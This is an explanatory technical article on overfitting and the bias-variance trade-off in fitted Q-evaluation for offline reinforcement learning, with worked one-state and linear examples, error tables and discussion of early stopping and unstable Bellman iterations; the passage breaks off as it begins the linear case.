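# Overfitting and the bias-variance trade-off in fitted Q-evaluation on finite offline data

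## What is fitted Q-evaluation, and what does it mean to keep fitting?

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates how well a rule for making decisions would perform, using records collected under a different rule. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. For example, a hospital may want to know how patients with sepsis would fare under a new treatment rule. Trying the rule on patients could be dangerous, but the hospital has records of what its doctors did and what followed. FQE makes this estimate by solving a regression problem (fitting a function to pairs of inputs and outputs), using the solution to set up another, and repeating this many times with the same records.

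Stopping this process early leaves the calculation unfinished, but continuing it lets chance patterns in the finite dataset affect the answer more, which is what overfitting means here. This is an example of the bias-variance trade-off.

### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the decision-maker takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$. The probability of each next state depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, scales down later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy is the average discounted sum of rewards from following it, starting from the states where episodes begin.

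FQE reaches that number by way of the Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\Big]$$

In words, the value of an action now is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

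A machine has a single state, "ready". Each hour the operator can run it, which earns 1 on average, or service it, which earns nothing. Either way, it is ready again an hour later. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and the policy is to always run the machine. Then $Q(\text{run}) = 1 + 0.9\,Q(\text{run})$, so $Q(\text{run}) = 10$. Servicing the machine once and always running it afterward is worth $Q(\text{service}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

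### The algorithm

An analyst who knew the probability of every transition could solve the Bellman equation directly. Here the analyst has only an offline dataset, a fixed set of $n$ recorded transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s_i')$. The policy that collected them is the behaviour policy, and the policy whose value the analyst wants is the target policy. FQE estimates that value as follows.

1. Start with a function $Q_0$ that is zero everywhere.
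2. For every recorded transition, compute a target $y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_i')\, Q_{k-1}(s_i', a')$, where $\pi$ is the target policy.
3. Choose, from some class of functions such as all the settings of a neural network's weights, the function $Q_k$ that minimises the average of $(Q_k(s_i,a_i) - y_i)^2$ over the dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $k = K$.
5. Average $Q_K$ over the initial states, weighting the actions as the target policy would.

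One pass through steps 2 and 3 is a Bellman iteration. The reward and the next state come from the logged data, but the next action comes from the target policy, which the analyst can query in any state. The analyst can therefore run FQE without knowing how the behaviour policy chose its actions.

For the machine, the function class can be a table with one entry per action, and the regression then averages the targets for each action. If the recorded rewards for running average exactly 1, the entry for "run" is 1 after the first iteration, 1.9 after the second, 2.71 after the third, and $10(1 - 0.9^K)$ after $K$ iterations. The entry after $K$ iterations is the value of running the machine for $K$ hours, ignoring all later rewards.

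Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced the method under its present name in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. They wanted to learn a driving policy from recorded data while limiting how much it braked and strayed from the centre of the lane, and they needed to check those limits without letting the policy drive. Their version starts from a random function and adds up costs instead of rewards. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues had described the procedure a little earlier, in *Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning based on the Synthesis of Artificial Trajectories*, as a way to use fitted Q-iteration for policy evaluation.

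FQE and related methods derive from fitted Q-iteration. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) gave the standard account of fitted Q-iteration, which looks for the best policy instead of evaluating a given one. Its targets are $r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s_i', a')$, so it values the next state using the action with the highest current estimate. FQE differs only in replacing the maximum with the average over the target policy's actions.

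Importance sampling estimates the same quantity without a Q-function. It multiplies each recorded trajectory's total reward by a weight, the product over all steps of $\pi(a \mid s)$ divided by the behaviour policy's probability for the same action. The estimate is correct on average, but the weights can become very large. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrate this with a problem much like the machine example, with one state and two actions. If the behaviour policy chose by coin toss every hour, only about one 20-hour trajectory in a million would run the machine every hour. That trajectory would get a weight of about a million and all the others would get zero. FQE pools every record of running the machine, whatever came before or after it, so a modest dataset is enough.

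However, FQE can be wrong on average, for reasons that don't affect importance sampling. Le and colleagues nevertheless found FQE clearly more accurate than importance sampling and two hybrid methods on a simulated car-racing task with raw images as states. On a small grid world, it was only about as accurate as the hybrids.

### Three ways to fit more

Someone who decides to "train longer" may be raising any of three counts.

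One is $K$, the number of Bellman iterations. If every regression were perfect, each iteration would multiply the largest error in the Q-function by at most $\gamma$, so at most $\gamma^K$ of the starting error would remain. This bound falls below 1% after 44 iterations at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For fitted Q-iteration, Ernst and colleagues suggest fixing the number of iterations in advance, as the smallest $N$ for which $2\gamma^N B_r/(1-\gamma)^2$ falls below a chosen tolerance, where $B_r$ is the largest possible reward. This rule doesn't take the size of the dataset into account, and it protects against stopping too soon but not against running too many iterations.

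In tasks that end after a fixed number of steps $H$, there is largely no need to choose the number of regressions $K$. Jamieson notes in the university lecture slides *Fitted Q-Iteration* that working backwards from the last step takes exactly $H$ regressions, whereas $K$ is a tuning parameter in the discounted setting.

The second count is the number of gradient steps in each regression. A neural network approaches the best fit in step 3 through many small parameter updates, which can be stopped early or late. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) set the two counts separately when using FQE to rank treatment policies in a sepsis simulator. They ran 20 Bellman iterations to match episodes of at most 20 steps. Within each iteration, they allowed up to 100 passes through the data and stopped once the error on a held-out tenth of the data did not improve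 for 10 passes.

The third count is the number of improvement rounds, in which an algorithm changes the policy to favor actions with higher values under the learned Q-function, called the critic. FQE has no improvement rounds because its target policy is fixed. Many methods for finding a good policy offline alternate between evaluating and improving the policy, so further training changes the quantity that the critic is supposed to estimate. Fitted Q-iteration improves the policy within each Bellman iteration, because each maximum in its targets makes a small change to the policy. Evidence that fitted Q-iteration gets worse with more iterations therefore does not necessarily apply to FQE.

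Most neural implementations also tie the first two counts together with a target network, a second copy of the network that supplies the values for the targets and stays frozen between updates. The program updates the original network at every gradient step and copies its parameters into the target network after every $m$ steps. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, describe this as partially fitted policy evaluation, in which each stretch of $m$ steps is one Bellman iteration with an unfinished regression. The regression becomes complete only as $m$ grows without limit, and only if gradient descent finds the best fit.

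So a run of 100,000 gradient steps that refreshes the target network every 1,000 steps performs 100 Bellman iterations. Doubling the run gives 200 iterations. It also gives the network twice as many updates on the same records, because each regression starts from the parameters where the last one stopped. A plot of error against training steps mixes these two effects, so if the error starts to rise, finding out which effect is responsible requires varying $m$ as well.

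For functions that are linear in a set of features, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact effect of $m$. Suppose the features in the data have average squared size $\lambda$ along some direction, and the gradient steps have size $\alpha$. Their formula implies that $m$ steps close a fraction $1-(1-\alpha\lambda)^m$ of the gap to the full regression solution in that direction. With $\alpha\lambda = 0.1$, ten steps close 65% of the gap. In a direction that the data rarely cover, with $\alpha\lambda = 0.001$, they close 1%. The procedure solves the same equation for every $m$, so if the iterations converge to a unique solution, that solution doesn't depend on $m$. However, $m$ does affect how fast they converge and, in some cases, whether they converge at all.

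### Bias, variance and coverage

An FQE estimate $\hat v$ of the true value $v$ depends on the dataset the behaviour policy happened to produce. Bias and variance describe how the estimate would behave if we repeatedly collected a dataset under the same conditions and ran FQE on each one. The bias is the average of $\hat v$ over these repetitions, minus $v$. The variance is the average squared distance of $\hat v$ from its own average. The mean squared error, the average of $(\hat v - v)^2$, equals the squared bias plus the variance.

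Suppose the dataset holds 25 records of running the machine for an hour, and the reward for an hour has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. After 10 Bellman iterations, the estimate averages 6.5 while the true value is 10, so its bias is −3.5. Its variance is 1.7. After 50 iterations, the bias is only −0.05, but the variance has risen to 4.0. The variance rises because every iteration reuses the same 25 rewards. If they average 1.2, the first iteration adds an error of 0.2, the second adds 0.18, and in the limit the estimate is too high by 2. The total error can fall at first and rise later, depending on how quickly the bias shrinks and the variance grows.

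In a simulator, one can measure all this by generating many datasets and running the procedure on each. Fonteneau and colleagues did so with 1,000 datasets of 100 transitions each from a toy control problem, using nearest-neighbour averaging as the regression. The procedure's estimates had higher variance than those of a rival estimator that never uses a transition twice. Fonteneau and colleagues suggest that the reuse of transitions is the reason.

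Outside a simulator, we have only one dataset. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, imitate drawing new datasets by resampling from the original with replacement. They resample whole episodes because transitions within an episode depend on each other. In their test, resampling single transitions gave a badly wrong estimate of the error.

The bias has three parts, and they respond differently to more fitting.

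Truncation bias is the error left because $K$ is too small. For the machine it is $-10 \times 0.9^K$, and further Bellman iterations remove it. Underfitting bias comes from regressions that stopped before they fitted their targets. More gradient steps per regression remove it, and in the linear case further Bellman iterations also remove it if they converge.

Misspecification bias is the error that remains, however much we fit, when the function class cannot represent the functions the algorithm needs. The standard guarantees require Bellman completeness, which means that the expected targets computed from any function in the class must also lie in the class, so containing the true Q-function is not enough. Jiang and Xie note that a richer class can violate this condition more badly than a smaller one, because it adds functions whose targets the class must also contain.

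An error bound from Le and colleagues has most of these pieces in one line. With high probability, and given enough data,

$$|\hat v - v| \le \frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,(2d + \epsilon) + \frac{2\gamma^{K/2}\,\bar C}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\right)$$

Here $d$ measures misspecification, and $\epsilon$ is the error from finite data, which halves when the dataset grows roughly fourfold. The last term is the truncation error, where $\bar C$ is the largest possible cost per step. The bound has no underfitting term because the theorem assumes every regression reaches its minimum. The amount of data required also depends on $K$, but only through $\log K$. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual error may behave quite differently as $K$ grows.

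The factor $\beta$ stands for coverage, or how well the dataset represents the states and actions that the target policy would reach. Jiang and Xie use a simpler measure for a single target policy. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of (discounted) time the policy would spend on that pair by the pair's share of the dataset, then take the largest ratio. If the behaviour policy ran the machine in only one hour out of ten, the ratio for "run" is 10, and it takes about 250 records to get the 25 useful ones. If the behaviour policy never ran the machine, the ratio is infinite.

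Distribution shift is the difference between the state-action pairs in the dataset and those that the target policy would produce. Step 3 minimizes error on the recorded pairs, but step 2 uses estimated values at the actions the target policy would take next, which may be rare or absent in the dataset. For an absent pair, a neural network still returns a value, but this is an extrapolation that no recorded reward has corrected, and the next Bellman iteration uses it to compute its targets.

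## Why can the error fall at first and rise later?

Each additional Bellman iteration removes part of the truncation bias from an FQE estimate, but it also feeds the dataset's chance errors into the estimate again. The total error falls as long as the first effect is larger than the second. In a problem with a single state, both effects have exact formulas, which give the iteration after which the error starts to rise and how much error further iterations add.

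### Bellman iterations with one state

Suppose, as with the machine, that the target policy always takes the same action and the world always returns to the same state. The dataset holds $n$ records of that action, whose rewards have mean $r$ and noise variance $s^2$. Write $\bar r$ for the average recorded reward. Starting from zero, FQE with a table gives, after $K$ iterations,

$$Q_K = \bar r\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}.$$

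The true value is $r/(1-\gamma)$. Over repeated datasets $\bar r$ averages $r$ and has variance $s^2/n$, so

$$\text{bias}^2 = \frac{\gamma^{2K} r^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{s^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-\gamma^K)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The squared bias falls to zero and the variance rises to a ceiling, but at different rates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $r = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and $n = 100$, the true value is 10. The first ten iterations cut the squared bias from 100 to 82 and raise the variance from 0 to only 0.9, so the error falls. Much later, the squared bias is close to zero while the variance is still growing, so the error rises.

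To find the turning point, let $x = \gamma^K$, which is the share of the value still missing. The mean squared error is $[\,r^2x^2 + (s^2/n)(1-x)^2\,]/(1-\gamma)^2$. Its derivative is zero where $r^2 x = (s^2/n)(1-x)$, which gives

$$\gamma^K = \frac{s^2/n}{r^2 + s^2/n}.$$

With 100 records, $r^2$ and $s^2/n$ are both 0.01, so the best $\gamma^K$ is one half and the best $K$ is about 69.

| Iterations $K$ | Share of value missing | Mean squared error, 100 records | Mean squared error, 10,000 records |
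|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 61.5 | 54.8 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 25.2 |
| 150 | 0.22 | 65.5 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 90.7 | 1.14 |
| 459 | 0.01 | 98.0 | 0.990 |
| no limit | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |

With 100 records, running to convergence raises the error from its minimum of 50 to 100. Predicting zero without any data gives the same error, so the later iterations cancel all the improvement from the earlier ones. With 10,000 records, the minimum moves to about 459 iterations, and stopping there gives an error about 1% lower than running to convergence.

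Let $B$ be the squared error of the starting guess and $V$ the variance of the converged estimate. The error at convergence exceeds the smallest error by the fraction $V/B$, which here equals $s^2/(nr^2)$. This fraction is 1 with 100 records and 0.01 with 10,000. For the machine with 25 records and a mean reward of 1, it is 0.04, and the error reaches its minimum of 3.85 at 31 iterations, then rises to 4.0 at convergence.

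If the average reward lies $z$ standard errors away from zero, $V/B$ is about $1/z^2$. At three standard errors, the error at convergence is 11% higher than at the best stopping point. The rise is large only when the mean reward is barely distinguishable from zero in the dataset. The best $K$ is then hard to choose, because its formula contains $r$, and the data provide the least information about $r$ when stopping early would help most.

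Running to convergence with 100 records doubles the error, while stopping at 69 iterations with 10,000 records multiplies it by 25. With plenty of data, it is therefore safer to run too many iterations than too few, at least in a problem like this one, where nothing diverges.

The best number of iterations, $K$, grows only with the logarithm of the dataset size, $n$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, once the dataset is large, each tenfold increase in $n$ raises the best $K$ by about 229. A rule that ignores $n$, such as iterating until $\gamma^K$ falls below 1%, gives 459 iterations for every dataset. This is the right number for 10,000 records, but with 100 records it leaves the error near its maximum.

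This behavior depends on FQE's initial estimate, $Q_0$. If $Q_0$ is a nonzero constant, the estimate after $K$ iterations is $\gamma^K$ times that constant plus $1-\gamma^K$ times the converged estimate. If $Q_0$ were exactly right, $B$ would be zero and the first iteration would already increase the error.

### Gradient steps in one regression

Gradient steps within a regression behave in much the same way, with one difference that matters a great deal for offline data: they fit some parts of the function far sooner than others. Consider a linear regression that starts with all coefficients at zero. Choose the axes so that the features are uncorrelated in the data, and let $\lambda_i$ be their average squared size along axis $i$ (an eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix). By the formula already given for unfinished regressions, $t$ steps of size $\eta$ fit the fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$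 of coefficient $i$. If the regression targets have noise variance $\sigma^2$, the fully fitted coefficient has variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$. The expected squared error of the coefficients is therefore

$$\sum_i \left[\theta_i^2\,(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda_i}\Big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\Big)^2\right],$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true coefficient. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive the same expression for infinitely small steps, with $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ in place of $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$. Each term has the form of the one-state formula, with $1-\eta\lambda_i$ playing the part of $\gamma$.

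In an example with two directions, one is common in the data, with $\lambda = 1$, and the other is rare, with $\lambda = 0.01$. Their true coefficients are 1 and 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. With 100 records and a noise variance of 1, the fully fitted coefficients have variance $0.01/\lambda$, which is 0.01 for the common direction and 1 for the rare one. The 100 records determine the rare coefficient only as precisely as a single record with a feature of size one would.

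| Gradient steps | Rare coefficient fitted | Squared coefficient error | Error weighted by data frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 3% | 0.24 | 0.0122 |
| 45 | 20% | 0.21 | 0.0120 |
| 200 | 63% | 0.44 | 0.0143 |
| 500 | 92% | 0.86 | 0.0185 |
| no limit | 100% | 1.01 | 0.0200 |

Gradient descent has essentially finished fitting the common coefficient within seven steps. Nearly all later change in the error comes from the rare coefficient. Its ratio $V/B$ is $1/0.25 = 4$, so its error at convergence is five times its minimum. The total squared error falls from 1.25 to about 0.21 near step 45 and then rises to 1.01.

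The last column weights each direction by how often it occurs in the data, as prediction error on new records from the behaviour policy does. In that column, the error rises only from 0.012 to 0.020. The rise is even harder to see on a held-out set, because noise in the held-out targets adds 1 to both figures, so the analyst has to tell 1.012 from 1.020.

Which column matters depends on the distribution shift. If the target policy acts much as the behaviour policy did, the last column describes the error in the target policy's value, and overtraining is a minor concern. If it mostly takes actions that the behaviour policy seldom took, its value may depend almost entirely on the rare coefficient. The squared error of that coefficient starts at 0.25, dips to 0.20 and ends at 1.00, so complete fitting gives four times the squared error of no fitting. Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues (2025),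 in *EarlyStopping*, a survey of the theory with accompanying software, call the coefficient error the strong risk and the data-weighted error the weak risk. Both split into a falling bias and a rising variance, but they generally have different minima.

Stopping every regression at step 45 usually would not protect FQE from the rare direction, because most implementations start each regression from the parameters where the last one ended. The steps therefore add up across regressions. Even if the targets never changed, 20 regressions of 45 steps would total 900 steps and fit 99% of the rare coefficient.

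Restarting every regression from zero would keep the shrinkage in place, but the shrinkage would compound from one regression to the next. In the one-state problem, suppose each regression fits only 90% of its target. The estimate then settles at the solution of $Q = 0.9(\bar r + 0.99\,Q)$, which is $8.3\,\bar r$ instead of $100\,\bar r$. The 10% shortfall in each regression lowers the final estimate by more than 90%, just as a lower discount factor would.

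### Early stopping as shrinkage

In both examples, the unfinished estimate is the finished one pulled part of the way back to its starting point, which statisticians call shrinkage. Multiplying a noisy estimate by 0.5 cuts its variance to a quarter but adds a bias of half the true value, so it reduces the error only if the estimate was noisy enough. Ali and colleagues point out that gradient descent shrinks the estimate most along the directions in which the data vary least, where the coefficients are also noisiest. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, has a similar effect. They prove that the coefficient error of gradient descent after time $t$ never exceeds 1.69 times that of ridge with a matching penalty of $1/t$.

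The idea is much older than deep learning. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, trace it to work in the 1970s on an iterative method for solving noisy equations. In their own simulation, they used gradient descent to fit the function $|x - 1/2| - 1/2$ to 100 evenly spaced points with noise of variance 1. They tried two kernels, each defining a different family of smooth functions. With both, the error reached its minimum within about 20 iterations and then began to rise. The noise variance was 12 times the average squared size of the function, so fitting the noise could add far more error than fitting the function could remove.

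The error does not always rise visibly after it falls. Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, studied a procedure that fits a simple smoother to the data, fits the same smoother to the residuals, adds the two, and repeats. After $m$ repetitions it has fitted a fraction $1-(1-\lambda_k)^{m+1}$ of the data along direction $k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the fraction that one application of the smoother fits. The variance grows with every repetition, but the increases eventually shrink exponentially, and the total never exceeds the noise variance of the data. In their simulations with 100 points, the error fell and then stayed nearly flat up to 200 repetitions. The error rose more clearly when they instead made a single smoother more and more flexible, which adds variance at a steadier rate.

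Bühlmann and Yu also prove that some finite number of repetitions always beats fitting the data exactly, provided the smoother does not already reproduce the data. The one-state formula has the same property, since the best $\gamma^K$ is above zero whenever the rewards are noisy. Neither result guarantees that the advantage is large enough to matter, and with 10,000 records in the one-state problem it was 1%.

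Wang, Venkatesh and Judd, in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning*, give a useful way of counting how much of a model is in use. They define its effective size after $t$ steps as

$$d(t) = \sum_i \Big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\Big)^2,$$

which grows from zero to the number of coefficients $d$. The variance part of the prediction error is then $\sigma^2/n$ times $d(t)$. In the two-direction example, the effective size is 1.04 at step 45 and 2 at convergence. An analyst who stops at step 45 is, as far as variance goes, using a model with barely more than one coefficient.

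Wang and colleagues divide training into three phases. In the first, the remaining bias dominates and the error falls steadily. In the second, bias and variance are of similar size and the error reaches its minimum. In the third, variance dominates and the error approaches its limit from below. The best stopping time grows like $\log n$, as it did for Bellman iterations, and the possible improvement grows with $d/n$, the number of coefficients per record. These results assume that the model can represent the truth and that the data cover every direction to some degree.

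With many directions, the best stopping time has no simple formula, because each direction has its own. In the two-direction example, the common coefficient is most accurate after about 7 steps and the rare one after about 45. A cruder rule is often good enough. Ziebell and colleagues cite a result that stopping at the first step where the squared bias no longer exceeds the variance gives an error at most twice the smallest possible, plus a small term for the size of the last step. In the one-state problem with 10,000 records, that rule would stop near iteration 239 with an error of about 1.65, compared with a minimum of 0.99.

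The squared bias depends on the unknown truth, so much of the theory is about stopping rules that don't require knowing it. Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, derive a stopping rule by solving the bias-variance trade-off for a broad class of regression problems. Raskutti and colleagues compute theirs from the data's eigenvalues and the noise variance, without a held-out set. They also show that beyond their stopping point, the expected error has a lower bound that grows with further steps. They find that training should stop earlier for richer function classes, and *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026), which analyses linear fits on top of a fixed random layer, concludes the same for noisier data.

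This theory describes one regression with fixed targets. FQE solves a sequence of regressions on the same records, and each regression's targets contain the errors of earlier ones. The results therefore apply to each regression by itself, but the sequence needs a separate analysis.

### Exact curves for value estimates

The closest precedent for such an analysis comes from temporal difference (TD) learning, which adjusts value estimates after each new episode by moving them towards observed rewards plus predicted later values. Singh and Dayan, in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning* (1998), derived the exact bias and variance of several such methods after every episode. They assumed a lookup table, episodes that end, rewards only at the end, updates only after each episode, and step sizes fixed in advance. A shorter paper from 1996, Singh and Dayan's *Analytical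 Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, gives the outline of the calculation:

$$b(t) = a + B\,b(t-1), \qquad C(t) = A + D\,C(t-1) + f\big(b(t-1)\big).$$

Here $b$ is the vector of biases and $C$ is the matrix of variances and covariances after $t$ episodes. The matrices $B$ and $D$ depend on the problem, the method and the step size. The variance depends partly on the bias of the previous episode, but the bias does not depend on the variance.

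They applied this to a random walk over 19 states in a row, with a reward of +1 for leaving at one end and −1 at the other, and found four kinds of error curve. In some cases the error fell steadily to a plateau above zero. In others it fell, rose and then levelled off. With larger step sizes it could fall and then rise without limit, because the variance diverged while the bias was still shrinking. More rarely, when the starting values were already close to the truth, the error rose from the first episode. The curves are exact, and the average of more than three million simulated runs matched them to four decimal places.

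Singh and Dayan also show that error curves estimated from simulation alone can be wrong. On a five-state walk with a large step size, the average over more than 12 million runs still disagreed with the exact curve because a few runs had enormous errors. After 198 episodes the average squared error was about 0.3, but the largest single value was above 200,000, and one stretch of 10,000 runs raised the running average from 0.3 to 2.4. An average over only 20 or 100 runs would most likely have missed these errors and produced a curve that was too low. Not every case with high variance had such long tails, and Singh and Dayan could not say what distinguishes the cases that did.

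These curves do not carry over directly to FQE, because each update behind them uses a new episode, while FQE reuses a fixed dataset. Their plateau also has a different cause. With a constant step size, the estimate is in effect a weighted average over recent episodes, so it keeps fluctuating no matter how many episodes are run. A smaller step size lowers the plateau, but FQE has no equivalent remedy because its variance comes from the dataset itself.

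Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach from tables to linear functions of many features. They too found plateaus, whose height depends on the step size, the batch size and the discount factor. When they set the discount factor to zero, which turns the problem into ordinary regression on noiseless rewards, the error fell to zero without a plateau. With a positive discount factor, the randomness of the next state keeps adding noise to the targets even when the value function is correct. Bordelon and colleagues state that their theory covers fresh batches, not a finite buffer of stored data.

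### Fresh data in each round

Suppose each Bellman iteration in the one-state problem used 100 newly collected rewards instead of the same 100. The errors of different iterations would then be independent and would partly cancel, and the variance would approach $(s^2/n)/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is 0.50 instead of 100. The squared bias and the variance would both approach their limits at the rate $\gamma^{2K}$, so the total error would fall steadily from 100 toward 0.50. In this problem, the error rises after its initial fall only because every iteration reuses the same rewards.

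That doesn't make reuse a mistake. By iteration 459, the procedure with fresh data would have used 45,900 rewards, and running FQE on all of them at once would reach an error of about 0.22. The only problem with reuse is that more iterations add no information, while the curve for fresh data reflects the benefits of both more computation and more data.

In ordinary regression, too, whether reusing data helps depends on the problem. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compare gradient descent, which uses the whole sample at every step, with a version that uses each record exactly once. On problems whose eigenvalues decay fast and smoothly, gradient descent is never much worse and can be far better. But they also construct problems where gradient descent is far worse, even with the best possible stopping time.

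With more than one state, the error can fall and then rise even on fresh data, as Singh and Dayan's random walk shows. In their examples, the bias always settled before the mean square of the estimates did. If the variance is still growing once the bias is gone, the total error has to increase.

Kearns and Singh, in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates* (2000), gave the first rigorous bounds on how TD errors shrink with experience. They divide learning into phases. In each phase they draw $n$ new trajectories from every state and replace each state's value with an average over its trajectories, using the first $k$ rewards and then the current estimate for the state reached. With $k = 1$ this is close to FQE with a table, apart from the fresh data. Let $\Delta_t$ be the largest error over all states after phase $t$. With rewards between −1 and 1, and with probability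 at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Delta_t \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/\delta)}{n}} + \gamma^k \Delta_{t-1}.$$

The first term bounds the sampling error of the $k$ new rewards. The second is the old error, discounted by $k$ steps. Applying the inequality $t$ times from a starting error of 1 gives

$$\Delta_t \le \frac{1-\gamma^{kt}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\log(k/\delta)}{n}} + \gamma^{kt}.$$

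In this bound, using more real rewards per update (a larger $k$) removes the initial error faster but adds noise from the extra rewards. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $n = 3{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for 25-step updates is 0.76 after one phase and settles at 0.74, while the bound for one-step updates is 0.95 after one phase but eventually reaches 0.48. For a fixed number of phases, the bound is therefore U-shaped in $k$, and it is best to start with a large $k$ and reduce it.

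Kearns and Singh tested this on five states arranged in a ring. At each step the process moves one state onward with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays put. Two neighbouring states have rewards of +1 and −1, and the others have none. With 40 trajectories per state in each phase, a discount factor of 0.98 and 5,000 runs per curve, the error did converge faster for larger values of $k$, but to a higher final level. A schedule that lowered $k$ over time beat every fixed value they tried.

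However, the bound is not U-shaped in the number of phases. It is a weighted average of the starting error and the final noise level, and the weight shifts steadily from the first to the second, so the bound can only fall throughout or rise throughout. This happens because the bound adds absolute errors. When bias and noise are independent, their squares add instead. If the starting error and the final noise level are both 10, the absolute errors halfway between them sum to $5 + 5 = 10$, the same as at either end, but the mean squared error is $25 + 25 = 50$, half its value at either end. This is the dip in the one-state example with 100 records.

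Other guarantees for fitted methods have the same limitation. The bound in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) again has terms for truncation, misspecification and finite data, and only the truncation term depends on $K$. In the bound of Le and colleagues, the finite-data term does grow with $K$ on a fixed dataset, but only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log K}$, because all $K$ regressions must succeed at once. Such a bound can guarantee that many iterations are not disastrous, but we can't use it to tell whether fewer would have been better.

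### When the error only levels off

For FQE with a table, the one-state formula has a direct generalisation. Let $\hat Q$ be the estimate at convergence and $\hat P$ the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the target policy, as estimated from the dataset. Starting from zero,

$$Q_K = \hat Q - (\gamma \hat P)^K \hat Q.$$

No row of $\hat P$ sums to more than 1, so the largest entry of the last term is at most $\gamma^K$ times the largest entry of $\hat Q$. The iterations therefore converge on any dataset, and the bias and variance of $Q_K$ approach those of the fully fitted estimate $\hat Q$. Once $\gamma^K$ is negligible, any rise in the error has ended and the curve is flat.

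The ratio $V/B$ determines whether the error rises noticeably before that. If the final estimate's standard error is a tenth of the distance from the starting guess to the truth, the one-state error ends 1% above its minimum, which on any realistic plot looks like levelling off. With several directions, the comparison applies to each one separately, and a single poorly covered direction can produce a clear rise if the target policy's value depends on it. The error of stable FQE therefore rises visibly before levelling off when there is little data, or little that covers what the target policy does, and otherwise levels off without a visible rise.

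The timing of a rise also helps to identify its cause. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the remaining change after 2,000 exact Bellman iterations in a table is about two billionths of the largest value. If an error curve is still rising after that many iterations, truncation and saturating variance can't explain it. One possible cause is slow fitting within the regressions. A direction with $\eta\lambda = 0.00001$ needs about 100,000 gradient steps to reach 63% of its final value, and it can add variance throughout. The other is that the function class makes the Bellman iterations unstable, so they magnify errors and the variance grows without limit.

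## When does another Bellman iteration amplify error?

With a table, each Bellman iteration multiplies the previous error by at most $\gamma$, so earlier errors shrink. Most other function classes share parameters between state-action pairs, so fitting one pair's value also changes the values of others. The multiplier can then exceed 1, in which case further iterations make the estimate worse even if every regression fits its targets perfectly.

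Another Bellman iteration can amplify error even when the estimate has only one parameter. Suppose the estimate is $\theta\phi$, where $\phi$ is one feature of the state-action pair, and every reward in the problem is zero, so the correct $\theta$ is 0. The dataset holds one transition, from a pair with $\phi = 1$ to a pair with $\phi = 2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $0.9 \times 2\theta = 1.8\,\theta$, and the regression fits it exactly by replacing $\theta$ with $1.8\,\theta$. A starting error of 0.01 grows to 3.6 after 10 iterations and to about 1,275 after 20, while the training error stays at zero. The error grows because raising the value at $\phi = 1$ raises the value at $\phi = 2$ by twice as much, and the dataset has no transition starting at $\phi = 2$ to correct it.

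Stopping each regression early slows the error's growth but doesn't prevent it. If each regression starts from the current parameter and closes a fraction $f$ of the gap to its target, the multiplier is $1 + 0.8f$, which is above 1 for every $f > 0$. If the second feature were −2 instead, the multiplier would be −1.8 with full fitting, but closing only half the gap would change it to −0.4, and the error would die out.

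### The multiplier in linear FQE

With many features, the multiplier becomes a matrix. Let $\phi_i$ be the feature vector of the $i$-th recorded pair and $\phi_i'$ the feature vector at the next state, averaged over the target policy's actions. The estimate is $\phi^\top\theta$, and each regression needs only three averages over the dataset:

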